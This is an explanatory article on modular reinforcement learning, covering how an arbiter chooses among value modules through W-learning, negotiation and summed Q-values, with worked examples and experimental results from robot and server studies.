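# How reinforcement learning agents with several value modules decide which one gets its way

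## Several reward learners in one agent

Modular reinforcement learning builds an agent out of several smaller learners, called modules. Each module has its own reward and its own estimates of how good each action is, but the modules share one body, which can do only one thing at a time. A household robot, for example, may have one module for picking up dirt and another for keeping out of people's way. When the dirt lies at somebody's feet, the two modules rate different moves highest, and a component called the arbiter has to select a single move. The arbiter may be a one-line rule or another learner, and researchers have disagreed since the 1990s about what it should be. Some designs follow the module that expects to lose the most value if its choice is overruled. Others add up the modules' values, train a further learner to decide, or give certain modules priority or a veto.

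Researchers in animal behaviour and robotics call this the action selection problem. In his Cambridge doctoral thesis, *Action Selection methods using Reinforcement Learning*, Humphrys (1996) distinguishes it from the more familiar problem of finding the right steps towards one goal. In action selection, the agent has several goals at once. These goals mostly conflict, and they may have no endpoint, as when an animal must keep both feeding and watching for predators.

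### One learner and one reward

A reinforcement learning agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. At each time step, the agent observes the state of the world, s, and takes an action, a. It then receives a reward, r, which is a number, and arrives in a new state, s′. The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process, in which the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state.

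The agent's task is to maximise the total of its present and future rewards, with later rewards counting for less. A discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, fixes how much less:

total = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

When γ is 0, only the immediate reward matters, but an agent with γ close to 1 will accept a loss now for a larger gain later.

The Q-value of an action, Q(s,a), is the total discounted reward a learner expects after taking action a in state s. That total depends on what the agent does afterwards, so every Q-value depends on an assumption about later behaviour. A lone agent with accurate Q-values for the best possible behaviour can look up the current state and take the action with the highest value, without needing a plan or a model of the world.

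Two standard methods for learning these values are Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, and Sarsa, whose name spells out the sequence state, action, reward, state, action. After each step both methods shift the old estimate part of the way towards a target, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of what comes next. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves. The updates, which Guidi, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Autonomous Agents*, give in the same form, differ in one term:

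| Sarsa | Q-learning |
|---|---|
| Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [r + γ Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)] | Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′,b) − Q(s,a)] |
| a′ is the action the agent actually takes in s′ | the maximum runs over every action b available in s′ |

Suppose the old estimate is 5, the step brings no reward, α is 0.5 and γ is 0.9. The new state offers two actions, worth 10 and 2, and the agent takes the one worth 2. Q-learning uses the highest value regardless of the action taken, so its target is 0.9 × 10 = 9, and the estimate rises to 7. Sarsa uses the value of the action taken, so its target is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and the estimate falls to 3.4.

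Sarsa is an on-policy method, which means it values an action by what the agent will actually do next, including mistakes and exploratory actions. Q-learning is off-policy and values an action as if the agent will always make the best choice afterwards. The chapter *Learning to Act* in the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: foundations of computational agents* points out that an off-policy learner can find the optimal policy even while acting at random, as long as it explores enough. The choice between the two methods matters more for a module than for a lone learner, because the agent's next action may be one that another module prefers.

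Either method can handle delayed rewards. Humphrys explains how with Watkins's example of an animal several moves from a waterhole. At first only the last action, drinking, gains a high value. The next time the animal steps into the state beside the water, the update for that step includes the discounted value of drinking, and on a later visit the step before it gains value too. If the drink is worth 10 and γ is 0.9, the values settle at 10, 9 and 8.1, counting back from the drink and ignoring anything after it. The animal then walks to the water as if it had planned the route, though it stores only a number for each action in each state.

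Watkins and Peter Dayan proved in 1992 that Q-learning reaches the optimal values in a Markov decision process. The proof requires a separate table entry for every pair of state and action, infinitely many visits to each pair, and a learning rate that shrinks at a suitable pace. Large problems violate the first two conditions. A designer who wants one learner to pursue several goals must also combine them into one reward function, and once that function has three or more different reward levels, their relative sizes change what the agent learns to do. The policy that collects the most reward may then not be the one the designer intended. Both difficulties give designers a reason to try several small learners instead of one large one.

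### Several learners and one body

A monolithic agent has one learner and one reward. A modular agent has several modules, and module i has its own reward rᵢ and its own table or network of values Qᵢ(s,a). The world behaves the same way for all modules, and only their rewards differ. At each step, every module computes its values for the actions available in the current state. The arbiter uses what the modules supply to choose one action, which the body carries out. Each module then receives its own reward for the result and updates its values.

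Humphrys's main test case is a simulated house robot with nine possible actions and a state of eight numbers, which cover dirt, walls, people, smoke, a plug and whether the robot is full. Five modules divide the work:

| Module | What it observes | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Dirt | dirt; whether the robot is full | 1 for picking up dirt, otherwise 0 |
| Plug | the plug | 1 for arriving at the plug, otherwise 0 |
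| Strangers | people and who they are | 1 while a known stranger is in view, otherwise 0 |
| Family | people and who they are | 0 when a family member is right there, otherwise 1 |
| Fire | smoke; whether a wall is in the way | 1 for putting out a fire, otherwise 0 |

No module receives the whole state. The plug module receives only one of the eight numbers, which is enough for its own goal because its reward depends only on where the plug is. With all eight, it would have to relearn the same values for every combination of dirt, people and smoke. A module needs just enough of the state for its own rewards and transitions to follow fixed probabilities. Leaving out the rest keeps the tables small and the learning quick. The rewards are also easy to write because, with only two levels and the higher one for the good event, the actual numbers don't affect the policy a module learns for itself.

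All five modules can learn from the same step because Q-learning can use any single transition, no matter which module chose the action or what the agent does next. For this to work, the modules must have the same set of actions, and every action must be tried often enough in every state that each module can tell apart. A module whose preferred actions were never carried out would have little to learn from, so Humphrys picked the winning module at random while the Q-values were forming.

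Each module learns a complete policy and could control the robot alone, but the robot would then perform poorly. Under the plug module, for example, it would never set out to clean a floor or put out a fire. Useful behaviour comes from how control passes between modules from state to state.

Arbiters differ in how much information they need from the modules. A module can send only its preferred action, that action with a number for its strength, or its values for every action. Humphrys describes a trade-off between how much the modules send and how sophisticated the arbiter must be. If they send only actions, the arbiter has to learn which module to follow in each state, but if they also send numbers, a very simple arbiter may be enough. Sending numbers is attractive in reinforcement learning because the modules already have them. A learner working alone uses its Q-values only to rank its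 actions, but the gaps between the values also show how much it would lose by taking its second choice. A hand-written behaviour that outputs only "turn left" gives an arbiter no such information on which to base a compromise.

### Designs that look similar

Hierarchical reinforcement learning also divides a task among modules, but the subtasks usually run one after another. Ring and Schaul's *Q-error as a Selection Mechanism in Modular Reinforcement-Learning Systems* describes how a module in such a system generally keeps control until it reaches its subgoal. A robot making tea, for example, would fill the kettle, then boil it, then pour. In a modular agent like the house robot, the arbiter chooses again at every step, so smoke can interrupt the cleaning at any moment, and the cleaning may never be finished. Long-Ji Lin's "hierarchical Q-learning" of 1993 also picks a module anew in each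 state, so it belongs with the modular agents despite its name.

"Multi-agent" learning normally involves several bodies, each carrying out its own action, so one robot can clean while another patrols. Modules that share a single body have a different problem, because a step used for one goal is unavailable to the others unless the action happens to serve them too. The terms can be confusing because Humphrys calls each module an "agent" and the whole robot a "creature".

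Some systems contain several learners but only one goal. People appear to choose both deliberately, using a model of what actions lead to, and habitually, using stored values. Guidi and colleagues describe an arbitration mechanism that weights the two systems by their reliability. It measures the habitual system's reliability by its errors in predicting rewards, and the deliberate system's by its errors in predicting the next state. Ring and Schaul's system also uses prediction errors to choose between learners. Its modules are simple linear learners that all learn from one common reward, and each also predicts the size of its own error. The module with the highest value after subtracting its predicted error gets control. Two such modules together quickly solved a small task that no single linear learner can solve.

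In both of these systems, the disagreement is about facts. Two estimates of the same quantity differ, so at least one is wrong, and an arbiter does well by finding the more accurate one. This is not enough when modules have separate rewards. The dirt module and the family module may both be exactly right about their own future rewards and still favour opposite moves, so their arbiter needs some principle for trading one reward against another.

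### Drives, the society of mind and shards

The idea is older than reinforcement learning. Ethologists, who study animal behaviour, have long used models in which hunger, fear and other drives compete, and the strongest one controls the body. Each drive's strength depends on the animal's internal condition and on what it senses. Humphrys traces these models to Clark Hull's work in the 1940s. Marvin Minsky's *Society of Mind* (1986) described the mind as many small agents in one body, with no need for a master. Rodney Brooks's layered robots of the same year are the special case in which higher modules always override lower ones. Humphrys gives the example of an ant with two modules. "Hide" always favours going to the nest, with strength 9. "Food" has strength 10 when the ant carries nothing and 5 when it carries food. The ant searches until it finds food and then takes it home, although neither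 module contains that plan. Drive models were weak in that designers mostly tuned such strengths by hand. Humphrys proposed deriving them from learned Q-values.

Shard theory has given researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue what people intend, a newer reason to study how values compete within an agent. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set out the theory in September 2022. It holds that reinforcement builds up many context-triggered influences on decisions, or "shards". The Center for Human-Compatible AI's summary, *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), gives the example of a friend's smile, which rewards and so strengthens the thoughts that led to it. LessWrong's *Shard Theory* page extends the claim to artificial networks. It is unsettled whether the claim will hold for very capable systems. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting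 AI motivations*, think a patchwork of motivations could suffice if training uses only a handful of reward functions, but expect varied training to favour more general motives. Researchers have to infer which values compete in a trained network, but the designer of a modular agent specifies them, so researchers can study the arbiter by itself.

### Three modules and four actions

A small example is enough to show how much depends on the arbiter. An agent has three modules, A, B and C, and in its present state it can take any of four actions. The modules' Q-values are:

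| Module | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Action 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 9 | 2 |
| C | 17 | 19 | 19 | 20 |

If each module controlled the agent alone, A would take action 1, B action 3 and C action 4. Four reasonable rules for resolving this conflict lead to four different actions, even though they all use these same twelve numbers.

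## Letting the module with most to lose choose

The simplest arbiter for the three-module example follows whichever module has the largest Q-value in the current state. Module C's 20 for action 4 is the largest number in the table, so the agent takes action 4. This highest-value rule is winner-take-all, meaning the arbiter carries out one module's preferred action unchanged. The rule doesn't account for how little module C would lose under a different action. C would get at least 17 from any of the four actions, whereas action 4 gives module A nothing when another action would give it 10. Humphrys built a family of arbiters that instead give control to the module that would lose most without it.

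### How much a learner wants an action

A module's Q-values show which action it prefers and, in Humphrys's words, "how much". His thesis illustrates the use of this with a switch, itself a Q-learner, that learns to choose between the house robot's modules. The switch learned, for example, to follow the dirt module when dirt was visible, and otherwise the plug module if the plug was visible, because each could then be expected to add to the robot's overall score. The modules' own Q-values already contained much of this information, so a very simple switch might be enough, one that lets through the action with the highest number attached. Humphrys calls that number W.

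One candidate for W is the module's highest Q-value, which gives the highest-value rule. Suppose module 1 values two actions at 1.1 and 1, and module 2 values them at 0 and 0.9. The rule follows module 1 and takes the first action, although the second would lower module 1's value by only 0.1 and raise module 2's by 0.9. A designer might try to correct this by enlarging module 2's rewards. However, Humphrys points out in *W=Q (Maximize the Best Happiness)* that the roles may be reversed in another state, where larger rewards would help module 2 win when it should lose.

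Other candidates are the gap between a module's best and worst actions, or the number of standard deviations by which its best action exceeds its average one. Both partly reflect what is at stake for the module, but neither depends on what the other modules propose. A module doesn't need to compete in a state where all actions are worth about the same to it, or where another module already proposes something that suits it. It can detect the second case only by observing what happens when the arbiter follows the other module. Humphrys therefore made the W-value an estimate of how much a module will lose in a given state if the arbiter follows another module instead.

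### W-learning step by step

The resulting algorithm first appeared in a technical report by Humphrys (1995), in *W-learning*. Each module i has a W-value Wᵢ(s) for each state s, alongside its Q-values. A time step runs as follows:

1. Each module proposes its own highest-valued action, aᵢ.
2. The arbiter finds the module with the highest W-value, called the leader, and carries out its proposal.
3. Each module receives its own reward, rᵢ, and observes the new state, s′.
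4. Every module except the leader updates its W-value:

Wᵢ(s) ← (1 − α) Wᵢ(s) + α [Qᵢ(s,aᵢ) − (rᵢ + γ max Qᵢ(s′,b))]

The term Qᵢ(s,aᵢ) is the reward the module predicted for its own proposal. The inner bracket is the reward it actually received plus the discounted value of the state the leader's action led to, assuming the module chooses every action from then on. Suppose a module's proposal was worth 10, the leader's action brings it no reward, and its best action in the new state is worth 5. If γ is 0.6, the inner bracket is 0.6 × 5 = 3, so the loss is 10 − 3 = 7. The learning rate is 1, then ½, then ⅓ and so on, which makes the W-value the plain average of the losses so far. If the next loss in the same state is 4, the W-value becomes 5.5.

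In ordinary Q-learning, the average difference between prediction and outcome shrinks to zero as the predictions improve. In W-learning it usually settles at a positive number, because a module predicts the result of the action it proposed but observes the result of the leader's action. The module measures only the consequences of the leader's action and doesn't need to recognise the action itself, so W-learning can combine modules that have different sets of actions.

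The leader's W-value stays fixed because a module that gets its way expects to lose nothing. If the leader updated too, its W-value would fall towards zero until another module overtook it, and the new leader's value would then fall in the same way. Raising the W-value of every overruled module would not work either, because the values would grow without limit. With the leader's value fixed, the competition can end once no other module's value exceeds it.

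Nothing corrects a leader whose W-value is too high. A random starting value could put a module permanently in charge, so all W-values start at zero or below. One unusually large loss could have the same effect. To prevent this, Humphrys chooses the leader partly at random at first, favouring high W-values, and gradually reduces the randomness. Each module then has several losses to average before one takes over for good. The Q-values should also be fairly accurate before the W-values settle, so the 1995 version gives W-updates little weight until they are.

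### Why the competition ends

For any one state, the losses that each module would cause the others by leading can be listed in a table. A module can take the lead only if its loss under the present leader is greater than that leader's W-value, so each new leader has a higher W-value than the one before. Because the table is finite, the lead must eventually stop changing. Humphrys proves that with n modules, this happens within n steps if the losses are known exactly and the module with the largest loss always takes over.

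W-learning has only samples of these losses, so Humphrys calls his convergence argument a sketch. He assumes a finite Markov decision process, settled Q-values and expected losses that all differ. An unrepresentative run of samples can still put the wrong module ahead for a time, though the averages should approach the true losses with more experience.

The process may also have more than one possible winner. Suppose module 1 loses 3 when module 2 leads, module 2 loses 9 when module 3 leads, and all other losses are zero. If module 2 leads first, module 1 overtakes it with a W-value of 3 and wins, because no module loses anything when module 1 leads. If module 3 leads first, module 2 overtakes it with a W-value of 9 and wins, because module 1's loss of 3 is too small to displace it. W-learning does not search for the largest loss in the table, because that would require each module to experience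 every possible leader many times.

### W-values for partial and full states

The house-robot modules observe partial states, which are enough for their Q-values but make their W-values less reliable. For example, the fire module may observe smoke in one particular direction. The dirt module's best action is sometimes to go the same way and sometimes to go the opposite way, but the fire module can't distinguish these situations. It has a single W-value for all of them, which averages over cases where it needs to compete and cases where it doesn't.

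If W-values depend on the full state, a module can compete harder in some of these states than in others, but the tables become very large. For eight modules, Humphrys counts 1,600 stored numbers with partial states and about 9.6 million with full ones. He replaced the large tables with neural networks, but training a network on one state also shifts its outputs for others, which makes it hard to keep the leader's W-value fixed. He therefore ran 30,000 steps with randomly chosen winners and trained the networks on the recorded losses. Each W-value then approximated a module's average loss over all its rivals rather than its loss to the one that would actually win. He expected gradually reducing the randomness to work better.

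### Negotiating within a single step

When all modules have the same set of actions, each can calculate its loss without having to experience it first. Module i subtracts its Q-value for the leader's action from its Q-value for the action it proposed. Negotiated W-learning uses this to run the whole competition within one time step. It starts with a random leader whose W-value is zero. If the largest loss among the other modules exceeds the leader's W-value, the module with that loss becomes leader and the loss becomes its W-value. This repeats until no other module's loss exceeds the leader's W-value.

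The losses in the three-module example are:

| Action | Proposed by | Loss to A | Loss to B | Loss to C | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0 | 8 | 3 | 8 |
| 2 | nobody | 4 | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| 3 | B | 9 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| 4 | C | 10 | 7 | 0 | 10 |

If C starts as leader, A would lose 10, so it takes over with a W-value of 10. Under action 1, B would lose 8 and C would lose 3, so A keeps the lead. If B starts, A takes over with a W-value of 9, which exceeds B's loss of 8. If A starts, its W-value is zero and B takes over with 8, but A would lose 9 under B's action, so A regains the lead and keeps it. The agent therefore takes action 1 whichever module starts as leader.

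Action 2 has the smallest worst loss, only 6, but no module proposes it, so negotiation never considers it. Humphrys, in *Minimize the Worst Unhappiness (revisited)*, describes a "pure" version of the rule that examines every action directly. It chooses the action a for which the largest value of

Qᵢ(s,aᵢ) − Qᵢ(s,a)

over all modules i is smallest. In the example this is action 2, a compromise that is no module's preferred choice.

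Humphrys compares the pure rule to John Rawls's principle of judging a distribution by how the worst-off person fares. If the agent applied that principle directly to Q-values, it would choose the action whose lowest Q-value across the modules is highest. A module with low values for everything would then be worst off whatever the agent did, and its slight preferences would decide every case. Measuring each module's loss relative to its own best action avoids this.

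Negotiation can also settle on a poor action when a better one is among the proposals. Humphrys gives an example with four modules, each of which prefers the action with its own number:

| Module | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Action 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1 |

If module 4 starts, module 3 stands to lose 0.5 and takes over. The others each lose 0.3 under module 3's action, and the negotiation ends. If module 1 starts, module 2 stands to lose 1 and takes over. Module 1 then loses 1 too, which is not enough to win the lead back, even though no module would have lost more than 0.3 under action 3. The pure rule always picks action 3, and Humphrys concludes that it should replace negotiation wherever modules share their actions.

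### The house-robot experiment

Humphrys compared several arbiters in the simulated house, where walls and entrances change position from run to run, people wander through trailing dirt, and fires break out at random and spread. A single scoring function defined good performance:

| Event or condition | Points per step |
|---|---|
| Putting out a fire | +5 |
| Picking up dirt | +1 |
| Arriving at the plug | +0.1 |
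| Getting in the way of family | −1 |
| A stranger in the house but out of view | −0.1 |
| A fire burning anywhere | −0.1 |
| A large fire | a further −0.5 |

The monolithic agent learned directly from this score. The robot has about 1.2 million possible states and nine actions, too many for a table on Humphrys's machine, so the agent used a small neural network for each action. The discount factor was 0.6 throughout. The best monolithic agent averaged 6.285 points per 100 steps over 20,000 steps in 30 different houses. A hand-coded program that dealt with fire first, then people, then a full bag and then dirt scored 8.612. The learned switch, with the five modules described earlier, scored 13.641.

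For the remaining methods Humphrys added three modules, which he rewarded for losing sight of walls, for keeping a wall in the same direction, and for identifying a person. The size of each module's rewards now mattered, because it affects how often the module wins. He therefore ran a genetic algorithm, a search that repeatedly combines and varies the best candidates so far, over combinations of eight reward strengths. The candidates numbered about 60 per generation, over about 30 generations. The modules never received the overall score as a reward, but the search used it to rank the combinations. The best ones were:

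| Module | Highest-value rule | W-learning, partial states | W-learning, full states | Negotiated W-learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirt | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| Plug | 0.41 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Lose sight of walls | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| Keep wall in same direction | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Identify people | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.14 | 1.00 |
| Strangers | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.08 |
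| Family | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.74 |
| Fire | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.34 |

Negotiated W-learning achieved the best score by a clear margin:

| Method | Modules | Search over reward strengths | Points per 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monolithic Q-learning | none | no | 6.285 |
| Hand-coded priorities | none | no | 8.612 |
| W-learning, partial states | 8 | yes | 13.446 |
| Learned switch | 5 | no | 13.641 |
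| W-learning, full states | 8 | yes | 14.871 |
| Highest-value rule | 8 | yes | 15.313 |
| Negotiated W-learning | 8 | yes | 18.212 |

Negotiation was also quick. With eight modules it can take up to nine rounds, but over 39,944 steps it averaged 2.3 rounds and never took more than five. About 68% of the competitions ended in two rounds and 30% in three.

The highest-value rule beat both learned versions of W-learning, although it ignores what the other modules would lose. Humphrys attributes this to the simplicity of the house. Nearly every module's goal is to move towards or away from something. When two moves are almost equally good for one module, they usually point in similar directions, so they are almost equally good for the others too. A small loss for one module could therefore rarely bring a large gain for another. The explanation is plausible, but he arrived at it after seeing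 the scores and did not test it in a world where such trade-offs are common. He left open whether W-values or plain Q-values are the better basis for an arbiter.

The ranking has other weaknesses. Humphrys never tested the pure version of his own rule or its main rival, adding up the modules' values. The learned switch had five modules, while most of its competitors had eight. The search over strengths fitted the other methods to the same score used to rank them. It would not have helped the switch, because the modules would have proposed the same actions. Humphrys gives one score per method with no measure of spread, and the best of many noisy scores probably includes some luck. All the results come from a single simulated world.

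### Priorities that emerge from competition

Once W-learning has settled, each state has a winning module, so the states are in effect divided among the modules. Humphrys mapped this division in an earlier and smaller world, where an ant-like robot carries food to a nest while predators move about at random. This world has 1,800 possible states, and the robot has three modules, for food, nest and predators. When the penalty for meeting a predator was small, the best robot's food module won 49% of the states, the nest module 35% and the predator module 16%. When the penalty was ten times the reward for a piece of food, the best robot's food module won 35%, the nest module 16% and the predator module 49%.

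In the food-gathering robot, the food module controls nearly all states in which the robot carries nothing. When the robot picks up food, the food module's W-values drop below zero and the nest module takes over. A negative W-value means that a module does better when the arbiter overrules it. The food module can receive no more reward until the robot delivers its load, but it does not observe the direction of the nest, so the nest module's proposals work better for it than its own. Together, the two modules produce a complete foraging trip, although neither plans one.

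Unexpectedly, the nest module beat the predator module mostly when the nest lay along a diagonal. The simulation rounded in-between angles to the four main compass directions, so only a diagonal reading gave the nest's exact direction, and the nest module had more to lose by not following it. These robots outscored the best of four hand-coded programs under four of the five scoring schemes that Humphrys tried. The exception was the scheme with the tenfold penalty for predators, where the hand-coded program scored 2.930 to the robots' 2.840.

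The share of states that a module wins only roughly indicates its influence, because a few crucial states may matter more than many rarely visited ones. A weak module may also win a state because its proposal suits a stronger one. Humphrys found such arrangements in the best house robot that used W-learning with partial states. The module for identifying people had negative W-values in seven of the eight directions in which an unidentified person might be, because the stranger module was already taking the robot closer to check. In the eighth, the two modules swapped roles. The plug module had almost no strength, but the robot passed the plug often enough while following the other modules.

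In the best solutions, the stranger, dirt and fire modules each won some states from the others, and the robot made progress on several goals during the same journey. Humphrys's fixed-priority program could not do this, and it scored less than half as much as negotiated W-learning. The competition between modules could also have produced a strict hierarchy, in which one module always overrides another, if one module's W-values had been higher in every state where the two disagreed.

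### One large loss against many small ones

In all versions of W-learning, the number of modules on each side makes no difference. One module that stands to lose 0.5 overrides three that would each lose 0.3. Humphrys defends this with a case in which module 1 values two actions at 10 and 0, while six other modules each value them at 3 and 5. Adding the values gives totals of 28 and 30, which favours the second action, but W-learning chooses the first because module 1 would lose 10 from the second and the others would each lose only 2 from the first.

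Letting module 1 choose is defensible because the second action's value of 0 suggests that module 1's opportunity will not come back soon, if at all. If module 1 could return to the same state two steps later, that action would be worth γ² × 10 to it, or 3.6 with γ at 0.6. The other six modules can make up a loss of 2 elsewhere, whereas module 1 may never contribute to the agent's total again. This argument works only if the modules' rewards are comparable in size. Otherwise, the gap of 10 might only mean that the designer gave module 1 large rewards.

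Humphrys also constructed a case against his own position:

| Module | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Action 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Action 4 is excellent for three modules, and only module 3 loses anything substantial under it. But if module 4 leads first in a negotiation, module 3 takes over with a loss of 1. Each of the others then loses 1 under action 3, which is not more than module 3's W-value, so module 3 wins and the other three get nothing. The pure rule doesn't favor any action, because the largest loss is 1 under every one. If action 3 were worth 1.01 to module 3, the pure rule would select it.

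Humphrys replies that such cases should be rare, because a state that is critical for one module will usually be unremarkable for the rest. A module that takes control in an emergency will therefore seldom cause emergencies for several others. This is an assumption about the agent's environment, and a designer would have to check it for each application. It looks reasonable for a robot whose goals concern different objects in different places, but much less safe when many goals depend on one resource, such as a battery, because a single decision can then harm them all. Humphrys recommended testing the summing methods in worlds where some modules can suffer irrecoverable losses, but did not do so himself.

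### Tests on a real robot and with deep networks

Surmeli and Gross (2002), in *Behavior Coordination for a Mobile Visuo-Motor System in an Augmented Real-World Environment*, tried the approach on a Khepera, a miniature wheeled robot, in a maze with coloured patches projected onto it. One module drove fast and straight while avoiding obstacles, another looked for blue patches and a third avoided red ones. A monolithic agent received all the modules' inputs and learned from the sum of their rewards. The researchers started the robot from seven positions and added up its average reward per step over all seven:

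| Method | Total score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Monolithic agent | 6.6 | 4.3 |
| Negotiated W-learning | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| Adding the modules' values | 1.9 | 3.1 |
| W-learning | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| W-learning, full states | −0.7 | 1.9 |
| Best single module | −3.9 | 4.8 |
| Random actions | −23.9 | 9.1 |

Negotiation was again the best form of W-learning, but its lead over adding the values was small compared with the spread of the results. The monolithic agent, which had come last in the simulated house, was now well ahead of the others. Surmeli and Gross point out that it could consider what is lost by moving from one goal to another and learn whole sequences of actions, while W-learning compares losses only in the present situation. They also blame the fixed weighting of the modules, since different weightings worked better in different states. The task was much smaller than Humphrys's,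 with three goals and an input that the monolithic learner could compress into 50 categories, so a single learner had a far better chance of learning it all.

Later researchers replaced the tables with deep neural networks so that W-learning could handle larger state spaces. *Deep W-Networks* (Hribar, Hackett and Dusparic, 2023) gives each module one network for its Q-values and another for its W-values. Hribar and colleagues tested this design on two standard small problems, driving an underpowered car up a hill and collecting undersea treasure.

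Rosero, Cardozo and Dusparic (2024), in *Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning Optimisation in Autonomous Systems*, then applied it to a web server that can switch between 42 configurations while running. One module had to keep response times short and the other had to keep costs low, with costs that the researchers had generated at random and arranged to conflict with speed. They compared deep W-networks with two methods that learned from a single combined reward, a deep Q-network and a simple rule that mostly repeats the best configuration found so far. Over the last hundred steps, averaged across eight runs, the results were as follows, with lower numbers better:

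| Method | Response time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Deep W-networks | 0.236 ± 0.120 | 0.168 ± 0.142 |
| Deep Q-network | 0.248 ± 0.041 | 0.139 ± 0.019 |
| Simple rule | 0.252 ± 0.055 | 0.119 ± 0.000 |

The W-networks were slightly faster, but the difference was well within the spread of the results, and they had the highest average cost. They came last on the sum of the two measures, with 0.404 against 0.387 and 0.371. Their results also varied more because they kept alternating between configurations, which Rosero and colleagues regard as useful flexibility. But in this test, the simple rule settled on one configuration after about 70 steps and got the best combined result.

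The W-update printed in their paper also differs from Humphrys's in one important term. It starts from the value of the action the agent carried out, whereas his starts from the value of the action the module proposed. Taken literally, the printed formula would drive every W-value towards zero as the Q-values became accurate, so the arbiter would have no meaningful differences to compare. This may be only a notational slip, but anyone implementing the method should use Humphrys's version.

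## Adding up the modules' values

W-learning decides by the size of one module's loss. The greatest mass rule takes every module into account. For each action, the arbiter adds up the Q-values of all modules, and the agent takes the action with the largest sum. The totals for the three-module example are:

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Action 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of Q-values | 28 | 28 | 29 | 22 |
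| Sum of losses | 11 | 11 | 10 | 17 |

The agent takes action 3, although its Q-value in module A is only 1. The modules' highest Q-values add up to 10 + 9 + 20 = 39, and the total loss under any action is 39 minus the sum of the Q-values for that action. Greatest mass picks the action with the largest sum, so it always minimises the total loss. The pure form of Humphrys's rule instead minimises the largest loss to any single module.

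Adding a constant to all of one module's values doesn't change which action greatest mass chooses. If module C's values were all 17 lower, they would be 0, 2, 2 and 3. The highest-value rule would then switch from action 4 to action 1, because A's 10 would be the largest value. Greatest mass would still choose action 3, since every sum would fall by 17. For the same reason, a module that values all actions equally has no influence on the choice. Multiplying a module's values by a number greater than 1 gives the module more weight, because it widens the gaps between them.

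### When the sum is exact

The best argument for adding is that, under certain conditions, the sum is exactly the Q-value that a monolithic agent would need. Suppose the designer wants the agent to maximise a reward r that is the sum of the modules' rewards, r₁ + … + rₙ. Let the agent follow any fixed policy, and let E stand for the average over everything that may happen after it takes action a in state s and then follows that policy. With t counting the time steps from 0, the agent's Q-value is:

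Q(s,a) = E[Σₜ γᵗ r(t)]

= E[Σₜ γᵗ (r₁(t) + … + rₙ(t))]

= E[Σₜ γᵗ r₁(t)] + … + E[Σₜ γᵗ rₙ(t)]

= Q₁(s,a) + … + Qₙ(s,a)

The second line replaces the reward with its parts. The third uses the fact that the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. This holds even when the parts are correlated, so the goals need not be independent. The sum is exact even if two modules rank the actions in opposite orders in every state.

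An agent that takes the action with the largest sum then chooses the same way as a monolithic agent that takes the action with the highest Q-value. If it adopts this rule as its new policy, it will do at least as well as before from every state. The modules can then learn the values of the new policy, and the agent can use them to improve on it again. In a finite Markov decision process, repeating these steps eventually reaches an optimal policy.

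The derivation depends on four conditions, the most obvious being that the modules' rewards add up to what the designer wants. Some modules can matter more than others, because the designer can build the weights into their rewards.

All modules must also use the same discount factor. Suppose module 1 uses 0.9 and module 2 uses 0.5. One action will bring module 1 a reward of 10 two steps later, and another will bring module 2 a reward of 12 after the same delay. Their discounted values are 8.1 and 3, so greatest mass chooses the first action. A monolithic agent with any discount factor above zero would choose the second.

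The modules' values must all refer to the policy the agent actually follows. If food lies to the north and water to the south, a food module and a water module may each output a value of 10, calculated as if that module will choose every later action. The sum then counts both rewards, although the agent may only have time to reach one. Learning the values on-policy, with Sarsa, avoids this.

Finally, each module must observe enough of the state to predict its own rewards under that policy. This condition is the hardest to meet, because modules save memory and learning time by leaving most of the state out.

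### What a module can leave out

Simpkins and Isbell (2019) illustrate the difficulty in *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning* with a bunny that has to find food and avoid a wolf on a five-by-five grid. The bunny, food and wolf can each be on any of the 25 squares, so there are 25³ = 15,625 states. A food module that observes only the bunny and the food has 25² = 625 states, as does a wolf module that observes only the bunny and the wolf.

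The food module would lose nothing by ignoring the wolf if it were always in charge, but the wolf module also influences the bunny's moves. When the wolf is close, the bunny will probably turn back before it reaches the food, so a step towards the food is worth less than usual. A food module that ignores the wolf learns an average of the step's values with the wolf near and far. The modules can therefore have small tables or exact values for the joint policy, but usually not both. Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, accordingly claim only that much smaller state spaces are possible "in some cases".

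If a Q-value is the sum of a term that depends on the state and action and a term that depends only on the state, dropping the second term doesn't change which action is best. Marthi, Russell and Andre (2012) state this lemma in *A Compact, Hierarchically Optimal Q-function Decomposition* and call it additive irrelevance. They apply it to rewards that arrive at different times rather than to different goals. In their example, a taxi driver who owns shares doesn't need to follow the stock market to decide which way to turn, because share prices affect the driver's future equally whichever way the taxi goes.

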